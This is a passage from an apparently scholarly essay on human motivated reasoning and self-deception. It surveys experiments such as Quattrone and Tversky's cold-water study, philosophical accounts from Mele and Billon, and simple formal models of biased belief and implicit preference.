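Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen studied such shifting standards in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). In one study, participants considered a man and a woman for police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education, and the researchers varied which was which. Participants tended to favour the man, and they decided that the job required whichever background he had. They didn't exaggerate his strengths, since they gave a woman with the same background credit for the same qualities. For a job that people associate with women, participants redefined the requirements in favour of the female applicant.

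When participants had to commit to the criteria before learning which applicant was the man, they stopped discriminating. This suggests that adjusting the criteria helped produce the preference for one applicant, and was not just a way of defending a choice already made. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust criteria, but weaker evidence that they do it because of a wish. Participants may have wanted a man to get the job, or they may have associated police chiefs with men without caring who was appointed.

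People may choose rules of reasoning in a similar way. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run was green. The likelihood that this is true depends on how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are, but people usually ignore how common the cars are. Zvi Ginossar and Yaacov Trope asked some participants to answer as if they were the lawyer for the company that owned the green cars. These participants did take the number of green cars into account, and when there were few, they thought it much less likely that the car was green.

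Here a one-sided aim led people to a better rule. Kunda points out that they may have thought harder about the problem in general, besides looking for a rule that helped their client. The patient could make the same discovery. If the disease is very rare, most people who test positive may be healthy, and he is right to say so. But he might not have thought of this if the rarity of the disease had counted against him.

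### What comes to mind

Once the patient has settled on a possible explanation, he searches his memory for support. He remembers, perhaps accurately, the cold he had on the day of the test, but does not think of how tired he has been since the spring.

Rasyid Sanitioso, Kunda and Geoffrey Fong found evidence of this selective recall. They led some students to believe that introversion was desirable and others to believe that extraversion was, then asked them for memories of their own behaviour. Those led to favour introversion were more likely to begin with a memory of behaving like an introvert, and they produced more such memories. In another study, students led to the same belief also produced these memories more quickly. A wish to look good to the experimenter might explain which memories students chose to report, but it is less likely to explain how quickly the memories came.

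Michael Ross and colleagues found that people persuaded that brushing their teeth was bad for them reported having brushed less often in recent weeks. These people may have searched their memories selectively, or they may have used their new opinion of brushing to work out how often they must have done it, much as Nisbett and Wilson's party guest worked out why she had enjoyed herself.

### Raising the bar

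The psychologist James Friedrich, and later Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, explained such differences in standards by proposing that people testing an idea try above all to avoid the mistakes that would be worst for them. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses this model to explain self-deception, as a later section describes.

A little decision theory makes the idea exact. Let *P* be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let *a* be the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *r* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. If you accept the claim, your expected cost is (1 − *P*)*a*, because you are wrong with probability 1 − *P*. If you reject it, your expected cost is *Pr*. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *P*)*a* is less than *Pr*, which means when

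*P* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

Suppose the patient is considering the claim that he is ill. Wrongly believing it would mean weeks of pointless dread, which feels to him like a harm of 9, while wrongly dismissing it feels like a harm of only 1. He will then accept that he is ill only if the probability is above 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the evidence makes it 0.8, he will go on living as if he were healthy. For the claim that he is healthy, the two harms are swapped, so the threshold is 0.1.

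This calculation assumes that he has to decide at once. Suppose he can take a second test that would settle the matter, at a cost of 0.5. He should take it unless accepting or rejecting the claim now has a lower expected cost. Accepting that he is ill costs less than 0.5 only if *P* is above about 0.94, and rejecting it costs less only if *P* is below 0.5. So if the first result makes it 80 per cent likely that he is ill, he will take the second test, but if it makes it 80 per cent likely that he is healthy, he will stop. People watching a strip of paper for a sign of disease might behave this way. Trope and Liberman likewise distinguish the confidence a person needs to accept an idea from the confidence he needs to reject it, and expect him to keep testing until he reaches one of them.

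The weights in this example reflect how much each mistake matters to the man when he is thinking about it. Ignoring a serious illness could kill him, but his dread is immediate and the harm from delay is still far off. Another man might be terrified of missing an illness and hardly mind a false alarm. If we swap the two weights, he will believe he is ill as soon as the probability exceeds 0.1. The model can therefore explain why anxious people sometimes believe what they fear, since it allows motives to lead to unpleasant conclusions as well as pleasant ones.

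A person can require strong evidence before accepting a conclusion without misjudging how probable it is. A jury may think a defendant very likely guilty and still acquit him because convicting an innocent person would be worse than acquitting a guilty one. If the patient is like the jury, he knows he is probably ill but has decided not to treat it as established, whereas the more familiar kind of wishful thinker has come to believe he is probably well.

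### Bending the probability

In *Wishful Thinking*, Caplin and Leahy (2019) model a change in the estimate itself. They assume that people feel better or worse now because of what they expect to happen later. Hopeful beliefs are therefore pleasant, but they carry a penalty that grows the further they depart from what the evidence supports.

Let *p* be the probability that an objective observer would give to some possibility, and *u* its utility, which measures how good or bad it would be for the person. The number θ measures how easily he can bend his beliefs. He then holds a belief *b* in each possibility, where

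*b* = *p* × exp(θ*u*) / (the sum of *p* × exp(θ*u*) over all the possibilities)

The function exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Dividing by the sum makes the beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the evidence puts the probability of illness at 0.80, illness has a utility of −1, health has a utility of 0, and θ is 1. Illness gets a weight of 0.80 × exp(−1), or about 0.294, and health gets 0.20 × 1, or 0.20. The patient therefore puts the probability that he is ill at 0.294 / 0.494, or about 0.60. He still thinks illness is more likely than health, but only slightly.

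He stops there because the model weighs comfort against a penalty. His comfort is the expected utility of his beliefs, which rises from −0.80 to about −0.60, a gain of 0.20. The penalty that Caplin and Leahy use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, divided by θ. The divergence here is about 0.11, and the gain exceeds the penalty. If he became certain that he was well, he would gain 0.80 in comfort, but the penalty would be about 1.61.

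The model also fits Kunda's claim that people bend their beliefs most when the evidence leaves them room. If the evidence puts the probability of illness at 0.99, the patient's belief falls only to about 0.97. If it puts the probability at 0.62, his belief falls to 0.38, so he thinks he is probably healthy even though the evidence makes illness more likely. If the evidence completely rules something out, its probability stays at zero, however much he wants it to be true.

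Caplin and Leahy do not claim that anyone performs this calculation, and they deliberately leave open whether people change their beliefs through selective memory, selective attention or something else. In their model, the penalty for a belief depends on how distorted it is, not on the harm it might do. A false belief that leads the patient to skip treatment therefore carries the same penalty as an equally distorted one that doesn't affect what he does. George Akerlof and William Dickens had included such harm in an earlier model, in which a worker who plays down the dangers of his job may go without safety equipment.

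The two models of the patient could be hard to tell apart from his behaviour alone. He may refuse treatment because he thinks illness unlikely, or because he thinks it likely but has a high threshold for accepting it. Caplin and Leahy make a similar point about their own model, which predicts the same choices for someone with distorted beliefs as for someone with accurate beliefs and unusual preferences. They suggest collecting data on people's beliefs as well as their choices.

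In a second version of the model, a person changes what he takes the evidence to mean and then reasons from it perfectly. Suppose the patient was as likely to be ill as healthy before the test, and that 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy people get a result like his. The probability that he is ill is then 0.80. With the same utilities and θ as before, the model predicts that he will believe that about 75 per cent of ill people and 32 per cent of healthy people get this result. From these figures, he correctly calculates that his chance of being ill is about 0.70. Checking his arithmetic would not reveal the error, which is in the figures he started from.

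### Noticing every step

Unlike the comparison of two retinal images, the patient's reasoning may be conscious. He can remember wondering about the test, reading an article on false positives, thinking of his cold and deciding not to worry. He also knows that he wants to be healthy. But he does not notice that he would have done none of this if the result had been good.

The influence of his wish is the difference between what he thought and what he would have thought without it. He can introspect only on what he did think, so attending more closely to the steps he took will not reveal the ones he would have taken after a different result. Checking his reasons one by one may not help either, since false positives do happen and he really did have a cold. Even if every fact he considers is true, he can be badly misled because he never looked for others.

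Kunda describes the result as an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. People do not realise that they have used only some of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Wanting to be accurate may not prevent this, and Kunda suspected that it could make things worse, because someone with a lot at stake will think harder and may build a better case for what he already hopes is true. Nobody had tested this properly at the time.

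The patient reached his belief by thinking about evidence, so more evidence can change it. A second and third bad result will probably convince him, as the perfect score convinced students that their opponent was good at history. In a visual illusion such as the Müller-Lyer lines, by contrast, you see one line as longer without any reasoning, so you have no step to reconsider.

The patient can also make up for some of what introspection cannot show him. When Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to capital punishment in 1984, they told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible. These participants were still harder on the study they disagreed with. The researchers asked others to consider how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite, and these participants' bias disappeared. The patient could ask himself whether he would have blamed his cold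 for a good result.

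## How a motive can stay hidden from its owner

The man with the blood test misled himself without having to hide anything. Billon's cancer patient, whom he calls Mary, is more puzzling. She sincerely denies her diagnosis but avoids her doctors, which she would have no reason to do if she were simply confident that she was well. She seems to be lying to herself, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that successfully.

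### Two paradoxes

In *Have we vindicated the motivational unconscious yet?*, Billon presents the difficulty as two short arguments. Let *P* be the claim that Mary is healthy. The *static paradox* concerns what she believes:

1. To deceive someone into believing *P*, you must believe that *P* is false.
2. If the deception works, the victim believes *P*.
3. Anyone who believes *P* and also believes that *P* is false believes the contradiction "*P* and not-*P*".
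4. So anyone who deceives herself into believing *P* believes a contradiction.

The *strategic paradox* concerns what she is trying to do:

1. To deceive someone intentionally, you must know that you are trying to deceive her.
2. For the deception to work, she must believe that you are not trying to deceive her.
3. Anyone who believes that she is trying to do this, and also believes that she isn't, believes a contradiction.
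4. So anyone who intentionally deceives herself believes a contradiction.

Mary may be irrational, but she would never say that she both has and does not have cancer.

Both arguments rely on the assumption that someone who holds two conflicting beliefs must also put them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) points out that a person can hold both without doing so, which weakens the static paradox. But a simpler form of the strategic paradox remains. A trick usually fails if the victim knows how it works, and Mary would know how the trick she played on herself worked.

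### Four accounts of one patient

Freud's notion of repression answers both arguments. On this account, Mary consciously believes that she is well and unconsciously believes that she is ill, so the two beliefs never meet. Her intention to deceive herself is unconscious too, so it doesn't give the trick away. Her hidden belief still affects what she does, which explains why she avoids people who might remind her of it. (This is the kind of blocked belief for which Stich made an exception.)

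The philosopher Donald Davidson instead argued that a boundary divides the mind. He thought Mary would have no motive to convince herself she was well unless she recognised the evidence that she was not. In his view, this recognition must therefore help cause the deception while staying separate from the resulting belief that she is well. Other philosophers, such as David Pears and Amélie Rorty, went further and described the parts of a divided mind as separate centres of agency, each with its own beliefs and aims.

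Billon objects that a separate agent inside Mary would have no obvious reason to deceive the rest of her. The deceived part would gain some peace of mind, but the deceiving part would still know about the cancer. One person's reason for wanting something is not automatically a reason for someone else to provide it, and the same should hold for two agents in one head. Davidson avoids this objection because he denied that his divisions contained little agents and described a single mind that is "not wholly integrated". But he then needs to explain what keeps Mary's two attitudes separate, and Billon doubts that he can do so without appealing to unconscious states, which would bring him close to Freud.

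Some philosophers have proposed that in self-deception, people deceive only their later selves. You can leave an unwelcome appointment out of your diary in the hope of forgetting it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of her crimes and writes false diary entries, expecting her memory to fade. When investigators arrive a year later, she trusts the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. She never simultaneously believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent.

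Mary could throw away her letters from the hospital and hope to remember the whole affair as a false alarm. But this plan would not explain why she denies her illness and avoids her doctors during the same week. Until the plan has worked, she should still believe she is ill, and once it has worked, she should have nothing to avoid.

Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, rejects the starting point of both paradoxes. Deceiving someone can mean simply causing them to believe something false. Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, mistakenly believing they were. He deceived his son in this sense without intending to and without knowing the truth. Mary might likewise deceive herself without ever having believed that she was ill.

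On Mele's account, her desire to be well biases how she treats the evidence. She may dismiss a scan she would have taken seriously if it were someone else's. She may count bad signs as good ones, for example by deciding that her doctor's gentle manner shows he isn't worried. Her attention may drift away from the subject because it is unpleasant, and she may search for stories of mistaken diagnoses while overlooking better information. Like Kunda, Mele thinks a desire can trigger ordinary habits of thought, and he stresses that this requires no intention to deceive.

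Mele lists four conditions that he considers together enough for self-deception, though not all of them are necessary. The person's belief is false, her motives biased how she treated the relevant evidence, this treatment caused the belief in the normal way, and the evidence she had favoured the opposite conclusion. He later added that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she reached her belief through critical reflection that she wrongly thought she had done properly.

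Mary may avoid her doctors because, although she believes she is healthy, she sees a significant chance that she is wrong. Mele counts someone as believing a claim if her confidence in it is above 50 per cent. If Mary is 70 per cent sure that she is healthy, she believes it, but a 30 per cent chance of cancer is enough to make her dread a clinic. Mele gives the same explanation of a case Rorty invented, in which a cancer specialist, Dr Androvna, believes that she does not have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters.

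### Whether bias is enough

Billon argues that Mele's account leaves out two features of the more severe cases of self-deception. People deceive themselves about some things they care about and not others, which he calls selectivity, and they show signs of inner conflict. Billon thinks a present intention to deceive oneself explains both features better than bias does. Since he rejects the idea of a divided self and thinks people are too rational to believe obvious contradictions, he concludes that the intention must be unconscious.

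The argument from selectivity, which comes from Bermúdez, is the weaker of the two. He observed that most of our desires do not distort our beliefs. Mary might want her sister to be well as strongly as she wants to be well herself, and yet accept her sister's diagnosis at once. An intention would explain the difference, because she might have formed one only about her own illness.

Mele can explain the difference by how bad each mistake would be for Mary, as in the threshold model of the last section. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and does not want it to come from exploited farmers. Since giving it up would be a great loss to him, he is easily convinced that it doesn't. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would have the same desire, but he would look more carefully because a mistake would damage his reputation.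 If we explained the difference by an intention instead, we would still need to know why Mary formed one about herself and not about her sister.

The signs of conflict are harder to explain away. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, describe an incident one of them saw at a gathering of doctoral students. A student who had produced nothing in about six years announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend said with a smile that she would never finish it, and she threw a full glass of sherry in his face. If bias had only made her too optimistic, we might expect her to find the remark silly.

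A strong suspicion might be enough to produce such a reaction. People are often angriest when someone says aloud what they fear may be true, even if they don't already believe it. So to refute Mele, a critic would need behaviour that makes sense only if the person believes the unwelcome truth. Such behaviour is hard to find, because someone who thinks she may well be dying has many of the same reasons to write a will as someone who is sure of it.

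Some of Mele's defenders add that a person who firmly believed the truth would not be deceived. If Mary knows that she has cancer and keeps her mind off it, she is avoiding a painful thought, as people often do. On this view, stronger evidence of a hidden belief gives us less reason to say that she is deceived. Billon's argument therefore makes an unconscious motive a reasonable hypothesis for severe cases, but it does not show that we need one to explain them.

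### Hiding what one is not aware of

Repression also has its own difficulty, which Billon calls the fundamental problem of the motivational unconscious. Suppose you close the door of a lecture room and so keep out a noisy man you hadn't seen. You closed the door intentionally, but you didn't keep him out intentionally, because you didn't know he was there. It seems that you must be conscious of something to act on it intentionally. If repression is intentional, as Billon's three conditions require, then Mary must be conscious of whatever she represses, even though repression is supposed to make it unconscious.

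Billon replies that "conscious" can mean either that a person can report a state and use it in reasoning, or that she feels it. He thinks that Mary feels her fear of dying but cannot identify it, like the traveller in his example who feels uneasy before a long voyage. She might take it for a vague anxiety or a physical complaint. She is therefore conscious of the fear in the sense that repression requires, because she feels it, but it stays hidden because she cannot report it or use it in reasoning.

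Billon also needs a kind of intentional action that doesn't depend on reasoning, and his example is addiction. An addict may sincerely want to stop and still go out to buy another dose. This isn't a mere reflex, because he would normally stay at home if someone threatened him with a gun. But he is acting on a craving he feels rather than on his judgement about what to do. Billon suggests that a similar impulse leads Mary to push her fear away.

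People do seem able to have a feeling without recognising it. According to the psychologist David Clark's account of panic attacks, people who don't realise that they are anxious may mistake a racing heart for a heart attack. The studies Berlin reviews in *The Neural Basis of the Dynamic Unconscious* are less helpful to Billon, who needs examples of feelings that people actually had. In these studies, patients with damage to the primary visual cortex react to emotional pictures they deny seeing, for instance by startling more strongly. Berlin regards such research as evidence that people can feel things without knowing it, but a stronger startle shows only that the picture affected the patient's body.

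His answer also fits Mary's fear better than her belief. Being afraid may feel like something, but believing that one has cancer has no particular feeling of its own. Without that belief, it is unclear how an unidentified dread could lead her to avoid her cancer specialist and not her dentist. Perhaps some part of her connects the dread with the illness, but then she has an unconscious belief after all, and Billon has not explained how she represses it. Or she may have learned to avoid certain people and topics because they make her feel bad. That is plausible, but Mele could accept it, since he already allows that unpleasant thoughts can drive attention away. Billon avoids the contradiction in repression by treating it less as a plan and more as an aversion.

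### Cheating on a medical test

The best-known experiment on self-deception is reported in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (Quattrone and Tversky, 1984). At Stanford, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then did the same again. They believed the study was about temperature and heart rate.

Between the two attempts, the researchers told the students that people have one of two kinds of heart, and showed them charts in which people with one kind lived longer. They told some students that a good heart makes people tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. Tolerance on the second attempt tended to change in the direction that students had been told indicated a good heart. Both groups had the same amount of exercise and practice, so neither can explain the difference. Changing how long they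 kept an arm in the water could not improve the students' hearts.

Most of the students denied trying to affect the result (29 out of 38, according to the popular website Exploring Your Mind). The site reports that 60 per cent of those who denied it said they had a healthy heart. The few who admitted trying had less confidence in the diagnosis, according to the Stanford University News Service. Amos Tversky concluded that denying the attempt to oneself is an essential step towards believing the good news.

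Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance believed their own denial, but also unconsciously believed that they had tried. Mele accepts that these students were trying and that most of them were sincere, but he sees no need for the unconscious belief. To explain their behaviour, we need only suppose that they wanted a healthy heart and thought that a certain change would be a sign of one. Mele compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents to love her, but believes her only reason is that she wants to be a lawyer. She can be wrong about her motive without unconsciously knowing what it is. The students could also easily deny having tried, since most people assume that they can't control how much pain they can stand.

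Mijović-Prelec and Prelec consider this account too simple. They argue that whatever changed a student's tolerance had to register both when she would naturally have stopped and when she actually did. It also had to produce the evidence itself, whereas ordinary motivated reasoning only interprets evidence. This is a good reason to think the students were pursuing a goal, but a system can register something the person doesn't believe. Someone late for a train can walk faster than usual without having any belief about her usual speed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence of a motive whose influence the students did not acknowledge, but weak evidence that they held two contradictory beliefs.

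An earlier attempt to demonstrate contradictory beliefs has a similar weakness. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices and asked them to identify the speakers. Some failed to recognise their own voice, although their skin showed the electrical response that usually accompanies recognition. Mele replies that the body may respond to a familiar voice before the person has enough information to form a belief about it. Other researchers found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances, so the response may indicate only familiarity.

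### When an action becomes evidence

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the cold-water result with a model in which people learn about themselves from what they do. Suppose a student has heard that good hearts tolerate more cold. She can't observe her own heart, but she can observe how long she keeps her arm in the water. In a simplified version of the model, the value to her of lasting *x* seconds is

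*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + λ × [the sum of *v*(*h*) × *p*(*h* | *x*) over both kinds of heart]

Here *u*(*x*) is how pleasant or unpleasant the water is, *v*(*h*) is how glad she would be to learn she had a heart of kind *h*, and *p*(*h* | *x*) is how likely she thinks it is that she has such a heart after seeing how long she lasted. The number λ measures how much this news matters to her.

Let λ be 1, and let a good heart be worth 10 to her and a bad one 0. If she stops when she naturally would, she feels no extra discomfort and thinks her heart is 50 per cent likely to be good, so *V* is 5. If she holds on for ten more seconds, the discomfort lowers *V* by 2, but she now thinks her heart is 80 per cent likely to be good, so *V* is 8 − 2, or 6, and she holds on. If she realised why she was holding on, she would learn nothing about her heart from the extra seconds. Her estimate would stay at 50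 per cent, and *V* would be 5 − 2, or 3. This fits the finding that students who admitted trying had less faith in the diagnosis.

In the model, someone can also keep up the pretence after it has stopped convincing her. If the student expects herself to hold on, stopping early may seem like bad news. Suppose stopping would lower her estimate to 20 per cent. Stopping would then be worth 2 and holding on 3, so she would hold on even though it no longer reassured her. The doctoral student may have been in this position. She may have felt she had to say she would finish, because saying anything else would have meant admitting defeat, but she may not have convinced herself.

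Later experiments found behaviour like that of the cold-water students. In *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman told women that their tolerance of pain was a sign of how good their skin would be in future. The women changed their tolerance in the favourable direction, but rated their own effort as if they had done the opposite. The researchers found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance revealed their self-control.

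In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) told people that speed indicated either high or low intelligence, then had them follow a dot as quickly as they could. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague rather than in precise figures. This resembles the limit that Kunda found on motivated reasoning. It also suggests that measuring the behaviour exactly and showing people the number would make such self-deception harder.

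### Forgetting on purpose

Mary's case would be easier to understand if people could push a thought out of memory. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green tested this with pairs of words. Participants learned the pairs, then saw one word from each. For some pairs they had to think of the missing word, and for others they had to keep it out of mind. In a later memory test, they remembered fewer of the words they had kept out of mind, and the more often they had done so, the worse they remembered them. Rewards for remembering made no difference, so the participants were probably not just withholding the words.

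Anderson and Green said they had found a mechanism for the voluntary form of repression that Freud proposed. The psychologist Daniel Schacter thought this was an overstatement, because nobody has a reason to repress an ordinary word. Later experiments by Brendan Depue and his colleagues used unpleasant material and found a larger effect on memory.

Kihlstrom made a more serious objection in 2002. A repressed memory is supposed to keep influencing the person and to return when the repression lifts. Anderson and Green had shown neither, so the words might simply have been lost from memory. They could have tested for a lasting influence by asking people to complete word fragments, as Warrington and Weiskrantz did with amnesic patients. Hypnotists, unlike Anderson and Green, could show that forgotten material was still in memory by using a cue to bring it back.

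The participants also knew what they were doing, since the experimenter had instructed them. Billon therefore treats the result as a case of deceiving one's later self. The result makes it more believable that Mary could weaken her memory of the consultation by refusing to think about it, but it does not show that she could do this without knowing it, or that the forgotten consultation would continue to keep her away from her doctors.

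### Denying a paralysed arm

After a stroke, usually one that damages the right side of the brain, some patients cannot move their left arm but insist that they can. Neurologists call this *anosognosia*, which means being unaware of one's illness. Several of these patients still behave as if they knew the truth. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described a woman who said that her left arm was fine and that the lifeless arm in her lap was her father's. When he asked her to touch her nose with her left hand, she used her right hand to lift her left hand and touch it to her nose.

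Anthony Marcel and his colleagues looked for such signs systematically in 2004. They asked patients how well they could do two-handed tasks, and how well the questioner could do them if he were in the patient's condition. Among patients with right-sided damage who denied their paralysis, between 15 and 50 per cent overrated their own abilities more than they overrated his. The researchers also asked in a confiding tone whether the weak arm was ever naughty. Most patients were baffled or said no, but five with right-sided damage said yes, and one said she was going to hit it if it didn't do what she wanted.

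In 2010 Gianna Cocchini and her colleagues compared what 30 patients with right-sided brain damage said about their paralysis with how they approached tasks. Eight denied the paralysis but acted as if they were aware of it, while two acknowledged it but acted as if they were unaware.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe a related case, a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. They asked him to say whether a target was present on a screen. When there was no target, he searched for a while before saying so. When there was one on the left, he also said there was none, but he answered about as fast as when he detected one on the right. He must have registered the target in some way, or he would have kept looking for it.

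The philosopher William Hirstein argues that only part of the patient's brain represents the paralysis, and that the patient herself neither believes she is paralysed nor intends to hide it. He notes that these patients have weak bodily responses to emotion, which suggests that they feel little conflict. His account seems a good explanation of the man who answered too quickly. It is less convincing for patients who admit the problem when asked in the right way, because being able to say something is among the best signs that a person, not just part of her brain, is aware of it.

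If patients can say that they are paralyzed, their knowledge of it is hardly unconscious. Marcel and his colleagues therefore suggest that the patients' awareness is divided, so that they are conscious of the paralysis from one point of view but not from another. Billon finds this closer to his own account of repression than to Freud's.

It is unclear whether a wish keeps the patients' knowledge out of their awareness. Marcel's group found that men overrated their ability to drive more than women did, but only when asked about themselves, perhaps because driving mattered more to their self-esteem. Some patients gave strange excuses for failing a task, such as "My arm has a cold", which the researchers interpreted as a desperate defence. Yet the split-brain patient who explained the shovel gave an equally strange answer with no obvious motive except to have an answer. In 2010 George Prigatano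 and his colleagues described a patient who denied her paralysis but readily acknowledged that she was blind. It would be odd if she wished more strongly to deny the paralysis than the blindness.

Motives probably contribute to some cases of anosognosia but are unlikely to explain all of them. The condition is also weaker evidence about Mary than it seems, because Billon's argument for an unconscious motive depends on people being rational enough to notice a plain contradiction in their conscious beliefs, and brain damage may have removed that ability in people with anosognosia.

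### Convincing oneself to convince others

None of this explains why people have a capacity to mislead themselves. Trivers thought it helps them mislead others. If so, people should overrate themselves more when they have someone to persuade, and the inflated opinion should make them more persuasive.

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016) tested both predictions. Participants completed a difficult mental task, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had outperformed other people. Before meeting anyone, all participants privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who had been told about the money were 50 per cent more overconfident. For example, if the others overrated their chances of having done well by 10 percentage points, this group would have overrated theirs by 15. This group also changed their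 minds less in response to objective feedback.

Some of the feedback was, by chance, more encouraging than it should have been, which let the researchers separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Participants who became more confident because of this luck were more persuasive when they met others face to face. Without this comparison, the researchers could not have told whether confident participants were more persuasive only because they had done better.

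The groups differed only in what they stood to gain, so the increase in private confidence suggests that more than a fixed bias was involved. Like the candidate who wants the post, the participants knew that they wanted the money, but presumably not that wanting it had raised their opinion of themselves. The experiment does not show that they intended to deceive themselves. Someone who expects to argue for her own ability may start to collect points in its favour and then be convinced by them.

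It also does not show that self-deception evolved for this purpose, since people might learn from experience that confidence is persuasive. The proposal does little to explain Mary's case, because she gains nothing by persuading her family that she is well, and she could die if she delays treatment. At most, it could explain her case if a capacity that evolved for persuading others still operates when there is nobody to persuade.

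## Tests that separate a motive from a mechanism

Schwardmann and van der Weele offered people money for persuading others, which changed what they wanted but left the task the same. A similar test could reverse what the candidate for the post wants. Before she reads her rival's next paper, the university could announce that the two will share a large grant if the paper does well. If a wish made her harsh about the earlier paper, she should be kinder to this one.

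The table shows what this change and three others should do to an error, depending on its cause.

| What the investigator does | If a motive causes the error | If a mechanism causes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses what the person wants and keeps the evidence the same | The error reverses. | The error stays the same. |
| Blocks one way of reaching the conclusion | The person finds another way. | The error shrinks or disappears. |
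| Provides a respectable excuse | A motive that the person would disown has more effect. | The excuse makes no difference. |
| Pays for accurate answers | The error shrinks if the money matters more than the motive. | The error stays the same, unless more effort would correct it. |

Kunda and Klein came close to the test in the top row with their history quiz, because they randomly chose which students would want the man to be good at history and which would want him to be bad.

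Uhlmann and Cohen's study of police chiefs shows how blocking one way of reaching a goal can provide evidence against a motive. Participants favoured the man unless they had to choose their criteria in advance. Those who had to do so could still have exaggerated his strengths, but apparently they did not. Perhaps their wish to appoint a man was too weak to persist without the most convenient justification. But the result also fits a mechanism that could bias the decision only through the choice of criteria.

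### A film as an excuse

The best-known test that gives people an excuse comes from *Avoidance of the Handicapped* (1979), by Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck, Angelo Strenta and Steven Mentzer. They asked people to watch a film at one of two screens. Someone was already sitting at each screen, and one of the two appeared to be disabled. When both screens showed the same film, 58 per cent of participants sat beside that person, but only 17 per cent did when the films were different.

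If the films are the same, a participant who takes the other seat has no obvious reason except to avoid the disabled person. If they differ, she can say she preferred the other film, and she may believe it. Snyder and colleagues inferred that many people wanted to avoid the disabled person but would do so only when they could appear to be choosing a film.

Taste in films cannot explain the result, so long as each film plays equally often at each screen, because people who cared only about the film would sit beside the disabled person about half the time. Distraction does not explain it well either. If the films had merely taken people's minds off their neighbours, the figure should have moved from 58 per cent towards 50, but it fell far below 50.

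The result is also hard to explain by fixed preferences for certain films and certain neighbours. Suppose that 58 per cent of people would rather sit beside the disabled person, other things being equal. Half the time, their favourite film should be on that side too, giving them two reasons to sit there, so at least 29 per cent of all participants should have chosen that seat. The groups were small, and chance might account for the difference between 29 and 17 per cent, but a second experiment found the same pattern.

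We cannot tell from the experiment whether the participants knew what they were doing. Some may have known that they wanted to avoid the disabled person and used the film as an excuse, in which case they were hiding their motive from others but not from themselves. To test this, an investigator could let people choose a seat when they were sure that nobody would ever learn where they sat. If they still avoided the disabled person mainly when the films differed, they would probably be making the excuse to themselves.

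The avoidance may not come from a motive. *Evolved Disease-Avoidance Processes* (2003) relates such reactions to processes that evolved to protect people from infection. A participant might feel vaguely uneasy near someone whose body looks unusual, without wanting to avoid anybody. Her belief that it is wrong to snub disabled people would keep her from acting on the unease when the films were the same, but when they differed, the unease would influence her choice without her noticing. One could test this by telling her that the man was injured in a car accident. If she wanted to avoid infection, she should no longer object to sitting beside him, whereas an automatic unease might well remain.

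### Preferences that return in mixed choices

Economists have since generalised the idea behind the two films. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (Cunningham, 2017) compares a person to a blind man with a guide dog. The man feels the dog pull but doesn't know what it has seen. If you tell him the crossing lights are broken, he can't correct for this, because he doesn't know how much of the pull came from the lights and how much from the traffic.

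Cunningham applies this to an employer who unconsciously favours men but intends to ignore sex. If two CVs are identical except that one belongs to a man, the employer can see that any preference for his CV must come from his sex and can disregard it, so the preference disappears. If one applicant also has a PhD and the other an MBA, the preference returns, because the employer feels drawn to the man but cannot tell how much of this is due to his qualification.

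Cunningham and de Quidt (2022) give a more striking example in *Implicit Preferences*. A manager chooses the woman whenever two applicants have the same qualification and the man whenever their qualifications differ. The manager therefore chooses a woman with an MBA over a man with an MBA, the man with an MBA over a woman with a PhD, the woman with a PhD over a man with a PhD, and the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA. These choices form a cycle, so no fixed ranking of the four applicants could produce them.

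In a simplified version of their model, the value of applicant *x* when the manager compares her or him with applicant *z* is

*u*(*x*, *z*) = *v*(*x*) + *s* × κ × θ(*x*, *z*)

Here *v*(*x*) is the value the manager explicitly gives the applicant, and *s* is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The number κ is 1 if her implicit preference favours men, −1 if it favours women and 0 if she has none. The strength of this preference's influence is θ, which depends on the comparison. The model's main assumption, which Cunningham and de Quidt call *dilution*, is that θ grows as applicants differ in more respects.

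Suppose the manager explicitly values women 2 points more than men, thinks the two qualifications equally good, and has an implicit preference for men. If the applicants differ only in sex, let θ be 0.5. The man gains 0.5 points and the woman loses 0.5, so she still wins by 1. If they also differ in qualification, let θ be 1.5. The man now gains 1.5 points and the woman loses 1.5, so he wins by 1.

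The reversal in the manager's preference is better evidence than her inability to explain her choices, since people may struggle to put into words reasons they are aware of. Complexity doesn't easily explain the reversal either. Having more to think about might make her stop paying attention to sex, but it would not make her reverse her preference.

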